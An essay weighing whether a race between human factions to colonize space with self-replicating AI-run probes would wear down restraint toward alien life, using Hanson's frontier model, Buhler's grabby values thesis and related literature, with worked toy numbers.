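# Would a race to colonize space erode human restraint toward alien life?

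## The question, and how a race could weaken restraint

Space colonization means settling planets, asteroids and open space beyond Earth. Proposals to reach other stars usually rely on uncrewed machines that would arrive before any people and start building, possibly where life already exists. Alien life here means any life that did not originate on Earth, from microbes to civilizations, and restraint means giving up speed, resources or territory to avoid harming it. Many people say they would not want alien life destroyed, but it is much less clear whether they would hold to that while several human groups raced one another to the stars.

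Suppose two factions, a state and a company, have each launched a craft toward the same star. (A faction is any human group able to launch its own expansion, such as a state, a company or a religious movement.) One of the star's planets has microbes in its seas but no larger life. The state would leave that planet alone, but the company wants its iron and has no interest in the microbes. If the state's craft arrives first and moves on, the company's craft takes the system some years later, the microbes die anyway, and the state holds one system fewer. If the state's craft stays to keep the company out, it has to build something there in a hurry, near the microbes it was supposed to leave undisturbed.

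Both craft need AI to run them, since advice from home would take years to arrive. AI researchers call a system intent-aligned when it tries to do what its operators want, whatever that is. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee this in very capable systems, but suppose someone works it out. The state's AI would then spare the microbes because the state wants them alive, and the company's AI would strip the planet just as diligently. Intent alignment does help with oversights. If an operator orders a craft to claim star systems but forgets to mention life, an intent-aligned AI would ask about it or guess that the operator cares. It could still guess wrong, or fail to notice life on a planet. But intent alignment offers no protection against a faction that has thought about the microbes and does not care, and it makes that faction far more capable.

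### Probes, hops and the reachable universe

The craft in the example are self-replicating probes, often called von Neumann probes after the mathematician John von Neumann. Each can build a colony and more probes from material it finds on arrival, so a faction that builds the first few needs almost no further resources of its own to get the rest. A trip from one colony to the next is called a hop, and each hop produces one generation of colonies.

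*Eternity in six hours* (2013), by Armstrong and Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gives the fullest engineering sketch of how a civilization could spread between galaxies. They took their upper limit for the weight of a self-copying machine from a 1980 design by Robert Freitas, whose replicating machinery weighed 500 tons and needed 500 years to copy itself. Their own guess for a mature technology is 30 grams, partly by analogy with an acorn, which weighs about a gram and builds a tree. They then imagined taking Mercury apart to make a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun, which they estimate would take 31 years. Launching probes at every reachable galaxy would use at most six hours of the swarm's output with the 30-gram machine, or up to 11,400 years of it with the 500-ton one. These figures assume technology that nobody has. Armstrong and Sandberg single out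 rocket efficiency and dust between galaxies as the weakest points. If large dust grains were ten times as common as they assume, probes would struggle to get beyond our own group of galaxies.

Filling a single galaxy would be easier. According to *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026), astronomers and engineers have argued repeatedly since 1960 that waves of such probes could fill the Milky Way in far less time than its present age. The paper also cites doubters, who point to limits on the probes' range, population control, and the chance that expansion stalls and leaves large gaps.

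*Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) borrows a distinction from ecology between species that breed fast (r-strategists) and species that live near the limit of what their surroundings can support (K-strategists). A probe needs only a tiny fraction of a system's material to copy itself, so the total that the system could support doesn't affect how fast it breeds, and the fast-breeding strategy wins. The paper concerns how to find probes, so applying this to alien life goes beyond it, but the implications seem mixed. A fast-breeding probe could use any asteroid instead of a living planet, but it would also have no reason to stay long enough to find out whether a planet is living.

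The territory we could reach is finite because nothing travels faster than light and space is expanding, at a rate that most cosmologists think is increasing. Ord (2021) calculated in *The Edges of Our Universe* that a signal leaving Earth now could eventually reach places that today lie up to 16.5 billion light-years away. We can see out to 46.4 billion light-years. The cube of 16.5/46.4 is about 0.045, so fewer than 5 per cent of the galaxies now visible are within reach. Ord warns that these limits would need reworking if the expansion does not keep accelerating.

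Faster probes can therefore reach far more territory. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that probes launched at half the speed of light could reach 116 million bright galaxies. At 80 per cent of the speed of light they could reach 762 million, and at 99 per cent 4.1 billion, about 36 times as many as at half the speed of light.

Light that leaves a year from now will fall one light-year short of the present limit, so on Ord's figure the reachable volume shrinks by roughly one part in 5.5 billion each year. Waiting a million years would put about 0.02 per cent of it out of reach. A faction with no rivals could therefore pause for a very long time to look for life and debate what it owes to microbes. It would risk losing much more by waiting only if others might expand first.

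Expansion also puts distant colonies out of contact with home. The physicist S. Jay Olson calculated how distant in *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* (2022). Let R be the greatest distance light could cover starting today, and let colonists spread at a fraction v of light speed, so they eventually reach a distance of vR. A colony at distance d can get a message home only if the trip out and the signal back both fit into the time available. That requires d/v + d ≤ R, or d ≤ vR/(1 + v). The colonies able to send a message home therefore fill 1/(1 + v)³ of the final volume. That fraction is about half at 26 per cent of light speed. At 50 per cent it is about 30 per cent, so colonies in most of the volume the faction settles can never tell the home galaxy what they found.

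### Three ways a race could wear restraint down

The state in the example wanted to spare the microbes. A race could thwart that wish in at least three ways, which need different remedies.

One way a race could weaken restraint is through selection, the process by which strategies that spread faster come to make up more of the population, whether or not anyone prefers them. If a state spares planets with life and a company spreads faster by using them, the company ends up with most of the stars, even though neither has changed its values. The economist Robin Hanson made the best-known argument of this kind. As Armstrong and Sandberg summarize it, a species spreading between stars will tend to evolve culturally towards rapid expansion, with no concern for leaving useful resources behind. Hanson was writing about waste, so applying his argument to alien life takes a further step, though a short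 one, since a planet left alone for its microbes is a resource left behind.

This kind of selection needs many generations. If the company claimed 1 per cent more systems than the state at every hop, and the advantage compounded, it would be 2 per cent ahead after two hops, and after a thousand it would hold about 21,000 systems for each one of the state's. Armstrong and Sandberg raise this objection to Hanson. In their scheme a faction shoots probes directly at distant galaxies, and at the extreme only two hops separate the original culture from all its descendants, which leaves little room for evolution. The objection is a good one if probes can fly that far without stopping. Even then, selection can still act on who sets out. If some factions wait to look for life and others go at once, the first wave consists of those that did not wait.

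Strategic pressure can weaken restraint even in a faction that still cares about alien life. For example, a state that wants to inspect each star system before building there may drop the inspections because it knows a competing company won't do them, and its craft may then strip a living planet. This pressure doesn't take generations to act and can begin before the first launch. Armstrong and Sandberg describe the same logic for rival alien civilizations, each content to see the universe left alone but afraid that another will seize resources and use them against it. They conclude that, since every civilization can follow this reasoning, each minimizes its risk by grabbing the universe first. The logic carries over easily to human factions.

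This argument supports claiming territory, but that need not mean damaging what lives there. Armstrong and Sandberg say that a civilization acting on this fear could leave "unused and unobtrusive police systems" everywhere and touch nothing else. So the pressure to claim territory threatens alien life only if holding a system requires heavy building, or if there is no time to look for life before landing. How far either condition holds is one of the main disagreements between optimists and pessimists about a race.

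Values could also change. The state's colonists keep their territory and face no particular threat, but a thousand years on they see no reason why anyone should have bothered about microbes. The computer engineer Wei Dai (2025), in *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, lists among the neglected risks of advanced AI that of power over future space colonies corrupting human values, "or perhaps revealing a dismaying true nature". The second possibility is more awkward, because it would mean that much of the restraint people now profess is empty talk about planets they do not own. Dai's entry is one line in a long list, and it is a worry rather than a finding. Armstrong and Sandberg offer some grounds for hope. With few hops, a civilization could more plausibly keep the same motives across all its colonies, and a single decision-maker could fix the programming of its probes for good. Intent-aligned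 AI does not help here by itself, because it obeys the descendants as faithfully as it obeyed the founders.

Strategic pressure, selection and value change would need different remedies. Factions that cut corners only out of fear would all gain from a promise they could trust, so an agreement might relieve strategic pressure completely. A faction that does not care about alien life has no such reason to sign, and selection would keep favouring it until someone outcompeted it, bought it off or stopped it. To prevent value change, a faction would have to bind its own successors, which many people would find objectionable even in a good cause.

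### What restraint would involve, and towards what

The most obvious form of restraint is to skip any system with native alien life. This gives up all of the system's material, and possibly a useful base for reaching the next one. Inspecting before building gives up less territory but takes time at every system, including the lifeless ones. The tools for it might already be on board, since Armstrong and Sandberg expect even a tiny replicator to have something like a mass spectrometer for finding raw materials.

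A faction could also settle an inhabited system but use only its lifeless bodies, since its probes would probably land on asteroids anyway. But a complete swarm of collectors at the distance of Mercury would shade every planet farther out, including Earth in our own system. A careful faction would therefore have to avoid both mining the living planet and blocking its sunlight. It could probably do this and still have enough energy to launch its probes, if the launches take only hours of a star's output.

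Guarding a system against other factions requires more, because it means stationing machines there indefinitely. Armstrong and Sandberg describe something similar, "police probes" that a dominant group could use to stop dissidents from escaping. The same machines could keep miners off a planet with microbes for as long as the probes lasted.

Last, a faction could wait before expanding at all. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) recounts that Carl Sagan and William Newman went further, warning that unconstrained self-replicating probes could become a dangerous infection of the Galaxy and suggesting that advanced civilizations may avoid building them. Armstrong and Sandberg think this assumes too much agreement. Everyone able to launch would have to want not to, or those who held back would have to be able to stop the rest. Humanity already includes groups that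 might want to launch, such as space enthusiasts, some religious groups, and utilitarians who want to fill the universe with happy lives.

How well any of this works depends on what is living there. Microbes are the hardest to notice because they may live under ice or deep in rock, where a quick survey would miss them, and they cannot resist anyone. Animal-like life on land would be hard to overlook from orbit, but from another star its planet might look much like one with only microbes, and animals could not stop a mining probe either. A technological civilization is easier to find. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review of ways to detect alien technology, suggests looking for transmissions and waste heat from active probes and artefacts, and similar signs could reveal the civilization that made them.

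A civilization that had radio but had never left its planet, which is roughly Earth's position, would be easy to find and nearly helpless. One that had begun to expand would be a rival. *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization* (Olson, 2016) finds that almost any plausible sighting of such a civilization means the observer's expansion will be limited to some extent, and that two of them in the right parts of the sky could hem a latecomer in on every side. Factions would have selfish reasons to be careful around neighbours like that. Microbes, animals and young civilizations would have only restraint to protect them, and they are the ones a race puts at risk.

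Most writing on races to colonize space concerns wasted resources or the welfare of future people in an otherwise empty universe, so its implications for alien life are largely inferred. Hanson's side argues that competition favours whoever expands fastest and cares least about what is left behind. The other side argues that careful factions would lose so little speed, and could hold what they settled with so few resources, that they would keep roughly their share. Others would rather not test which side is right, and want the factions to agree on rules while they are all still close enough to talk.

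## The case that the fastest expanders win

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) tries to explain why the stars around us look untouched, although the universe is old enough for someone to have passed through long ago. Astronomers had mostly answered by guessing at the character of advanced civilizations, and Hanson wanted to rely less on guesses. If nothing can travel faster than light and a wave of colonists keeps spreading for long enough, the colonists at its outer edge will be those who move fastest. We can then infer much of their behavior from what moving fast requires.

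The working paper describes stars as "oases" in a desert and treats planets only as material, though Hanson touches on native life in a few places in his other writings.

### Growth per hop

A single probe, which Hanson calls a seed, reaches a star and starts a colony. By the time the colony launches probes of its own, it has built up R resources, not counting those used for the launching equipment. Each additional probe takes C resources, and C is higher for probes that fly faster or better withstand dust and cosmic rays. The colony can therefore launch R/C probes.

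Most of them will fail in flight. The paper measures these losses by A, the number of probes a colony has to launch for one of them, on average, to survive a hop of length x. A would be 1 if nothing ever failed, and it rises with distance. So long as there are empty stars to land on, the average number of new colonies that each colony founds is

G = R / (C · A).

Hanson also needs T, the time from one landing to the next, which covers slowing down, growing, and flying the distance x. A colony that stays longer before launching gets a larger R but also a longer T. A colony that sends its probes farther gains more distance per hop but loses more of them. The lineage moves outward at speed x/T, which is always lower than the speed of the probes because the lineage does not advance while it is building.

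The colonists at the stable frontier are those who achieve the largest x/T with G = 1, which means that on average only one of the probes a colony launches survives to settle. Suppose instead that each frontier colony founds two more. Some colonies could then launch a little sooner or aim a little further, giving up part of their surplus while still replacing themselves. Their descendants would pull ahead and multiply, forming a new frontier beyond the old one. This can repeat as long as any colonists have surplus growth to trade for speed, so it stops only when G = 1. If G falls below 1, the lineage dies out.

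At the frontier, the winners of the race only just replace themselves, which is slightly odd because we tend to picture them as the ones who breed the most. A colony may grow enormously, but its descendants use up all of that growth on flights as long and as hurried as the lineage can survive. Numbers increase further back, since each generation on average drops a little behind the frontier and leaves more successors there.

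### A toy colony

The following numbers are made up for illustration, and nobody has estimated them for real technology. Suppose a colony needs 10 years to land and 10 years to grow, and then launches 1,024 probes at half the speed of light. Half of the remaining probes fail over every 5 light-years. A hop of x light-years takes 2x years, so T is 20 + 2x years.

| Hop (light-years) | Years per generation | New colonies per colony | Speed of the lineage (fraction of light speed) |
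|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | 256 | 0.250 |
| 25 | 70 | 32 | 0.357 |
| 40 | 100 | 4 | 0.400 |
| 50 | 120 | 1 | 0.417 |
| 60 | 140 | 0.25 | 0.429 |

Longer hops always give a higher average speed, because the 20 years of landing and growing are a smaller share of the total time. But beyond 50 light-years, each colony leaves fewer than one successor. The fastest sustainable expansion therefore uses hops of 50 light-years that take 120 years each, an average of about 0.417 of light speed.

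A lineage that hops 40 light-years at a time, with each colony founding four more, soon has vastly more colonies than the lineage hopping 50. After 12,000 years, though, it has advanced 4,800 light-years, while the longer-hopping lineage has advanced 5,000. The longer-hopping lineage's farthest colonies are thinly spread, but any that switch to shorter hops can multiply in territory that the other lineage hasn't reached.

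The best time for a colony to leave follows from the same numbers. Suppose it doubles its probes every year for ten years, reaching 1,024. If it could double them once more, it should wait, because an eleventh year would add 5 light-years of range and raise the expansion speed to 0.420 of light speed (55 light-years in 131 years). Waiting is worthwhile as long as the number of probes grows by more than about 41 per cent in the extra year. The baseline of 10 years assumes that growth drops below this rate after the tenth year, perhaps because the easily accessible material has run out.

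Hanson proves a general version of this. If probes face the same risk of failure over every light-year, frontier colonists don't launch until growth at their colony begins to slow. To the extent that the earliest colonists behave like frontier colonists, they won't leave our solar system in earnest until economic growth here starts to slow. That growth has a long history of speeding up, so the race might not begin for a long time.

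A frontier colony also never runs out of uses for material. Suppose half of its plain probes fail over every 5 light-years, but its engineers can make tougher ones that lose half over every 10. On a 50-light-year trip, one in 32 tough probes would survive, compared with one in 1,024 plain ones, so the colony should be willing to use up to 32 times as much material on each tough probe. In Hanson's example, a million probes that penetrate twice as far are worth a trillion plain ones. Because spare material can always be used to go faster, any kind of self-denial gives up some speed.

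### What has to be true for this to work

The argument rests on assumptions that Hanson states fairly openly:

- Colonists differ in what they want, or new preferences keep turning up among them, and descendants mostly resemble their ancestors.
- Each colony can act on its own preferences without anybody's permission.
- Nobody can enforce a claim to an empty star, so whoever lands first gets it.
- Colonists cross space in many short hops.
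- All this goes on long enough for small differences in speed to add up.

Ten years later, Hanson added more assumptions in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), a book chapter about our descendants a million years from now. He assumed that technology has stopped improving and is much the same everywhere, that developing neighbouring stars together brings few gains, and that capturing a star someone has already developed isn't worth the effort. These assumptions prevent people behind the frontier from catching up. Hanson concedes that on Earth, populations well behind a frontier have recently competed well with those on it because of economies of scale, which would have to be missing among the stars for his argument to hold.

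The chapter also assumes that our descendants have seen no sign of intelligent aliens nearby who could get in their way. Its implications therefore apply to microbes, animals and civilizations too young to resist, not to a clash with an equal.

Armstrong and Sandberg reject the assumption of many hops, whereas Hanson assumes outright that nobody will build a probe that can travel a million light-years quickly and reliably in one go. The argument is easier to make within a single galaxy. The toy colony would need about 2,000 hops and 240,000 years to cross the 100,000 light-years of the Milky Way. A lineage that lost a tenth of a light-year per hop to its rival would finish 200 light-years behind.

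Armstrong and Sandberg suggest that a single decision-maker could fix the probes' goals permanently. This would stop goals from diverging after launch, but if careless and careful factions both launched probes, perfect copying would preserve the goals of both. Hanson thinks that, given many generations of competition, one or two colonists determined to win at any cost might be enough for colonists like them to prevail.

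An agreement would have to tackle autonomy and unenforceable claims. According to the chapter, the time to do this is early, before colonists with varied aims are beyond the reach of threats and rewards from the centre.

### Where restraint enters the sums

Hanson expects life on the frontier to be "hardscrapple", meaning tough and without luxuries. Colonies there would put very little into anything that doesn't speed up growth or travel. They would neglect what happens to a star system after their probes leave, and how the probes affect the space they cross. In the chapter, Hanson asks whether our descendants will build huge mansions, carve gas clouds into sculptures, or isolate planets of primitive life to study how they evolve. Some "settled descendants" might, but frontier colonists would not. In this account, only those who have stopped competing to expand would protect alien life, and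 they would do it out of curiosity, since Hanson doesn't mention any obligation to the microbes.

Hanson's equations don't include restraint, but it would change several of their variables. Looking for life before building adds years to T. Leaving a living planet alone lowers R if a colony would otherwise have used its material. Passing over inhabited systems forces some probes to fly on or settle for worse targets, much like raising A. Each of these changes lowers the best speed the lineage can sustain. A careful lineage can still expand, but an otherwise identical lineage that takes no such care will outrun it.

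That settles the direction of the effect but not its size. If looking for life adds a month to a generation of 120 years, the careful lineage loses about 0.07 per cent of its speed, which would matter only in an extremely long race. If it means staying in orbit for an extra century, the lineage falls to little more than half its rival's speed. The frontier condition gives no reason to expect either delay over the other.

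*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021), which Hanson wrote with three colleagues, treats individual motives as mostly irrelevant to selection. On Earth, competing species, cultures and organizations have tended to expand into new territory when they could. Local processes can halt or reverse an expansion, but they have rarely stopped it everywhere without wide coordination. A restrained faction may understand this and still choose to lose, and the 2008 chapter allows that some colonists would be happy to do so because they think winning requires too great a sacrifice.

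Hanson (1998), in *The Great Filter*, expects that some of our descendants would colonize space even if most of them preferred to stay at home or keep the universe in its natural state, as long as society left enough people free to act on a minority view. When imperial China closed itself to exploration, for example, European powers filled the gap. The essay adds that an expansion near light speed would go ahead "easily overpowering any less developed life in the way".

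The paper also casts doubt on nature preserves. Some groups might leave a few places alone for what they could learn there, but they would learn less from each additional preserve, and groups that use more of their resources have an advantage over groups that use less. Space is also so large that keeping "poachers" out of a preserve would take a lot of resources. The state in the opening example has the same problem with the company. A faction that values living planets for themselves, and not for the information in them, would avoid the problem of diminishing returns, but it would still have to use resources to guard them.

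Hanson estimates at least a 5 per cent chance that the scenario's assumptions fit at least 5 per cent of our descendants. This is a modest claim, and a reader could accept it while thinking that the scenario will probably never happen. But even 5 per cent of our descendants would be a concern, because they would be the people near the frontier, who would reach living planets first.

The 2021 paper is even more cautious about any one civilization. It allows that there may be only a tiny chance that selection within a civilization leads to sustained rapid expansion, but argues that a few exceptions could have a vastly disproportionate effect on the universe. That is a good argument about what the universe will look like, since there may be a great many civilizations and only one needs to expand this way. But it is a poor guide to what humans will do, because we are only one civilization. If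 our chance of ending up in such a race is tiny, any alien microbes we find are probably safe from it.

*Against the Empire*, a 2008 attack on the idea that advanced civilizations must expand, uses Hanson's conclusion as an argument against expansionism. It calls the burning of the cosmic commons "almost a reductio ad absurdum for expansionism" and argues that because we can see the danger so early in our development, we should make sure to avoid it. Foresight does help, and nothing in Hanson's model prevents a civilization from acting on it. But a selection argument doesn't depend on anybody wanting the outcome. If ten factions read the warning and nine hold back, the tenth faces less competition, so foresight has to lead to some constraint that binds the tenth as well.

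### Would only the peaceful get that far?

Some astronomers had earlier argued the opposite, that the greedy and violent destroy themselves early, so anyone who reaches the stars in large numbers will be peaceful.

The astronomer Michael Papagiannis argued in *The Evolution of Technological Civilizations* (1988) that stars are too far apart for a civilization to realistically ship resources between them, so it can live for millions of years only if its use of matter and energy hardly grows. He had concluded in a 1984 article that only civilizations that swap material growth for other goals survive, and that the galaxy fills with "stable, highly ethical and spiritual civilizations".

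In a 1983 essay, Sagan and Newman argued that territorial and aggressive civilizations don't last long once they have invented apocalyptic weapons. Nearly every individual in the surviving societies must have learned mutual respect, so the societies that live long enough to colonize widely are the least inclined to conquer.

Newman and Sagan had earlier given other reasons for the same conclusion in *Galactic Civilizations* (1978). Colonies spreading even at the speed of light could not keep up for long with a population growing at 2 per cent a year, so every lasting society has to control its numbers. If its members stopped ageing, selection might favour those who cared most about staying alive, and such people would avoid anything as dangerous as starflight. They also raised the possibility of a "Codex Galactica", a law forbidding anyone to colonize or contact inhabited planets. This restraint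 would work because one very old and powerful civilization imposed it on the rest.

When Newman and Sagan modelled spreading populations with low rates of growth and emigration, the frontier moved slowly. Colonists from the nearest civilization would take some 30 million years to reach Earth, or about 13 billion, roughly the age of the universe, with no population growth. But low growth does not by itself make a frontier slow. In the toy colony, the frontier moves at two-fifths of light speed while each colony replaces itself only once. Hanson objects that models like theirs assume a crude link between crowding, emigration and the frontier's movement, when colonists could choose from a wide range of behaviour.

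*The Great Filter* contains the main objections. The peaceful outcome could explain an empty sky only if it followed very reliably from situations like ours, and the astronomers gave no reason to expect that. Hanson knows of no correlation between an appetite for colonizing and an appetite for fighting, apart from the fact that powerful groups temporarily do more of both. Competitive populations tend to fill new niches and avoid wars that would hurt them badly. Even if an early catastrophe left only people who preferred to stay home, the urge to expand would return as long as people kept varying and those who expanded left more descendants.

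*The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (2011) argues that limits to growth can explain why we see no sign of alien civilizations only if almost all societies collapse before they start colonizing other stars. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014) says many arguments of this kind commit a "monocultural fallacy", roughly the mistake of expecting everyone to behave alike.

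Papagiannis's version seems to merit the same answer. A civilization that uses up its own system will decline there, but if it launched probes first, its descendants will be growing elsewhere. Frontier colonies in Hanson's model do this at every star.

A filter that removes aggressive civilizations doesn't need to be nearly perfect to matter for humanity. If it removed seven in ten, it couldn't explain why we see no sign of aliens, since the other three in ten would have filled the galaxy. But it would still protect microbes in our path, because an aggressive humanity would probably be removed before reaching them. Sagan and Newman could therefore be right about humanity even if they are wrong about the galaxy in general.

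Even so, the respect they describe is between groups that can destroy each other. The state and the company in the opening example could divide the stars by treaty, keep the peace for a million years, and still strip every living planet in their territories. A faction that learns not to attack a nuclear-armed rival learns very little about how to treat something that can't fight back.

### What the fastest leave behind

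If frontier colonists care so much about speed, they will also leave a lot alone. Hanson compares the colonization wave to a wildfire that burns up the kindling but mostly spares the slow-burning trunks. The wave leaves behind large quiet regions full of unused resources, which is how the working paper explains the sky we see. On this account, a wave of aliens could have come through here long ago, taken whatever they could use quickly, and missed the Earth, which would make us an example of native life that colonists passed over.

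So the fastest expanders may not be the most destructive per planet. Hanson (1999) explained in *Burning Cosmic Commons*, a mailing-list post, that they use up whatever lets a new colony grow fast. If probes grow faster on comets than on asteroids, we might find systems with plenty of asteroids and hardly any comets. In the toy colony, anything that can't support growth of about 41 per cent a year isn't worth staying for. A large rocky planet with oceans might well fall short of that rate and be left alone, because its gravity makes it hard to launch from and most of its material lies deep inside. The company in the opening example wants a planet's iron, but a company in a hurry might prefer a metal asteroid.

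Some star systems would also never be colonized. As stars fill up, more probes arrive to find someone already there. The toy colony launches 1,024 probes. If they can't tell which stars are empty, then once fewer than one star in 1,024 is empty, a colony founds less than one successor on average. At least one star in a thousand or so would therefore stay untouched. Probes that could spot empty stars from a distance would leave fewer untouched.

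These refuges might not last. In March 1998 Wei Dai suggested to Hanson by email that competing regions would concentrate their resources on their borders, so their interiors might stay relatively untouched. Hanson (1998), in *Re: Burning the Cosmic Commons*, doubted that this would last long. Slower waves could follow the first and live on what it left, and the 1999 post predicts that life that stays for a long time will eventually fill everything in. A second wave from the same starting point at 79 per cent of the first wave's speed would reach about half the volume. Within that half, the first wave's haste would only delay the threat to a planet with microbes.

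Hanson thinks it likely that a few colonists in the first wave would stop chasing the frontier and settle where they were, filling the empty regions fairly quickly. Competition selects against this only weakly, since a lineage that diverts a tiny fraction of its resources to those who stay can keep up with the frontier for a long time. The character of those who stay is therefore somewhat arbitrary, and they might well include people who would cordon off a living planet and study it. The values of those who stay would prevail over most of the colonized volume.

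Selection for speed thus leaves more room for restraint in the interior than at the frontier, but gives no reason to expect it there. The settlers who stay behind descend from the fastest expanders, and whether any of them care about microbes is mostly luck. The chapter assumes that conquering even a moderately developed star takes far more resources than it yields, so the first settlers can hold it indefinitely. If they eventually decide to mine the living planet, a more careful faction that arrives a thousand years later won't have the resources to stop them.

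## The case that the least cautious values win

Hanson's frontier model predicts how the fastest colonists would behave, but it leaves the values of the people who settle behind them mostly to luck. Buhler (2023), in *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis*, makes a broader claim about whoever ends up holding the territory. "Grabby" is the word Hanson's 2021 paper uses for aliens who expand fast and visibly change the space they take. The argument goes:

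1. Whatever people want, they have some reason to gather resources and spread to new territory, since both will help them get it.
2. Some values encourage this more than others. A faction that wants to spread for its own sake will probably colonize more, or more efficiently, than one that hates being the direct cause of something like "space pollution".
3. So the factions and civilizations that end up with the most resources will tend to be those whose values are best suited to grabbing.

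Buhler calls this trivially true, and it nearly is, but it holds only if all else is equal. The groups that most want territory aren't necessarily the best at getting it. A zealous movement that launches before its probes work will lose to a less eager company with better engineers. Buhler is also "pretty uncertain" how much the effect matters. If the values people hold hardly differ in how well they suit expansion, the thesis is true but not very interesting.

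### Inside a civilization and between civilizations

Selection of this kind could act inside one civilization, as its grabbiest members come to control more of its resources. It could also act between civilizations, if the grabbiest ones get more territory. Buhler thinks the relative importance of the two depends mainly on whether a civilization locks in its values early, making them practically impossible to change. If it does so before grabby values have had time to spread, only the competition with other civilizations remains. Otherwise, the competition inside it matters far more, because there is much more room for selection there. Buhler credits that last point to Hanson.

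A race between human factions takes place within one civilization. If the state and the company from the opening example both fix their probes' goals before launch, the company may still end up with most of the stars, but no colony will be greedier than the company was at launch. But if colonists can change their goals, each new colony may differ from the one that founded it, and selection can favor the greedier ones.

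Buhler gives two reasons to expect selection inside a civilization to be stronger than we might think. First, very capable AI could make it fast. Second, people today can value almost anything and still get by, a condition Hanson calls the "dream time", but agents struggling to survive in a civilization bent on colonizing space probably couldn't. Buhler also cites the political scientist Allan Dafoe, who worries about "value erosion", in which intense competition pushes decision-makers to sacrifice any human value that gets in the way of performance.

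Intent-aligned AI doesn't remove this problem. In the comments under the post, Buhler suggests that the race will happen, or be worth running, only if AI is roughly aligned with its creators and nobody has locked in its values. Otherwise the creators' values wouldn't be competing. Will Aldred adds there that misaligned AI would probably undo some of the earlier selection, since its values could be almost anything.

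### The cautious faction's handicap

Buhler thinks the thesis supports a gloomy conclusion, that the most powerful civilizations don't care much about suffering. Imagine two factions that both want to fill the stars with happy lives, but one hates suffering and the other doesn't mind it. Large-scale colonization could cause suffering, for example through wars between colonies or through simulated minds that feel pain while doing useful work. The faction that hates suffering will want to think before it builds, and may give up some projects, while the other can start at once. We can measure a faction's handicap by the harm it expects to do, by its own standards, for each unit of good it creates, so a faction that sees no harm in anything it does has a handicap of zero.

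Buhler doesn't discuss alien life, so applying this to microbes is an inference, though it seems a fairly safe one. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the state counts each system it settles as a gain of 1 and each living planet it destroys as a loss of 50. If one system in 100 has life, settling all 100 gives the state a net gain of 50, while sparing the living one gives it 99. The state should therefore be willing to give up almost half its expansion to avoid destroying that life. If only one system in 10,000 has life, it should give up no more than about half a per cent. The company would give up nothing in either case.

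These are upper limits, since caution may require little sacrifice. They also assume that the state is willing to weigh the loss of planets against harm to microbes. A state with an absolute rule against killing alien life would give up any number of planets to follow it, and so would have the largest handicap.

Some simulations also suggest that care slows expansion. *Virulence as a Model for Interplanetary and Interstellar Colonisation* (2013) models a civilization as a parasite and its planet as the host. In its simulations, civilizations that colonized more sustainably spread much more slowly, if they spread at all. But the model is, as the paper stresses, highly simplified, and a civilization could use a planet sustainably without sparing what lives on it. The paper also argues that the galaxy's mix of stars and planets would favor some strategies over others, so the most ruthless one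 needn't win everywhere.

Cautious factions that understand what they would lose by delaying may grab territory as fast as anybody and pursue their own values afterwards. Selection would then do little to favor less cautious values. Buhler calls this the "convergent preemptive colonization argument" and takes it more seriously than the hope that everyone will discover the same moral truth. Buhler cites the researcher Carl Shulman, who argued in 2012 that agents who want a universe full of happy people would be nearly as grabby as "locusts", which want only to expand.

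This works well for goals that can wait. A faction that wants to create happy lives loses little by doing so a million years late, but nobody can postpone sparing a planet that their probes are already mining. The state could postpone the debate about what it owes to microbes, but it would need to identify the planets that have life and do as little as possible near them in the meantime.

If the state objects only to killing the microbes itself, it will expand less, and perhaps not at all. If it objects to anyone killing them, its concern for alien life gives it a reason to hurry, so that it arrives before the company does. Many people think that causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it, so I would guess that the first objection is more common.

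### Would selection have time to work?

One commenter under Buhler's post thinks selection between civilizations is extremely weak and selection within them is fairly weak. The people now trying to control advanced AI seem grabbier than average, but not drastically so. Strong selection would need many different agents competing for a long time, with the successful ones gaining influence or reproducing more.

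Buhler replies with a story about "pure grabbers", who want territory almost for its own sake, and "safe grabbers", who want it only if they can expand safely. If the two run separate projects, Buhler expects the pure grabbers to win, just as we should expect AI companies that optimize for capabilities to beat those that optimize for safety. If the safe grabbers instead join the pure grabbers and try to make the project more careful, they hinder it, and it gradually sheds all but the few who don't push very hard for caution.

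I find the story about insiders more worrying for alien life, because biologists who care about microbes would probably join an existing space program rather than found their own. If one of them asks for a six-month survey of every system, colleagues could promise the same results without the survey, and after a few budget rounds the biologist would have no say in the missions. But this depends on the decision being made repeatedly. A company that launches all its probes in a single decade makes it once, and a biologist with friends on the board might win.

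Buhler accepts that selection is weak now but says this is because the space race hasn't started. So we can't judge from today's politicians and executives how strong it would be later. But the first factions to leave would have values that selection had hardly affected.

Other commenters raise technical doubts. One argues that extreme greed gains almost nothing if some future engine lets even a mildly grabby civilization travel at nearly the speed of light. Another compares advanced technology to the summit of a mountain. If the only path up requires covering half your planets with computer chips, anyone who refuses will lose to those who don't. If there are many paths, those who refuse can take a different one. For microbes, the outcome depends on whether a faction can reach top speed without using living planets. If it can, refusing to use them puts it at very little disadvantage.

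### Races that begin before anyone launches

Selection may also start much earlier. Some writers on spacefaring civilizations describe a series of races, each of which leaves a few winners with most of the influence. Different chemistries of life and kinds of planet compete to produce civilizations. Once one intelligent species takes over its planet, its regions compete, then its states, then its companies, and finally the individuals who control the most powerful AI. Perhaps ten people would then shape most of what the civilization does in space, or ten thousand if control is less concentrated.

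If each of those seven races eliminated only half the field, fewer than one contender in a hundred would be left. But this is little evidence of how the winners would treat alien microbes. The likely winners on this account are clever, rich, ambitious and good at working in teams, and none of these traits implies contempt for alien life. Some of the pressures favour decency. Trade rewards people who keep their word, groups that punish freeloaders do better, and nuclear war removes civilizations that can't cooperate. The account makes the case for this picture without reviewing the case against it, and it treats disasters like nuclear war as a weaker influence than the races.

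The picture also leaves out chance. Ten people could hold almost any values, and one passionate naturalist among them might affect the outcome more than seven rounds of selection. But an agreement to protect living planets would do little if those ten didn't sign it.

### Fast, long-lived and possibly quiet

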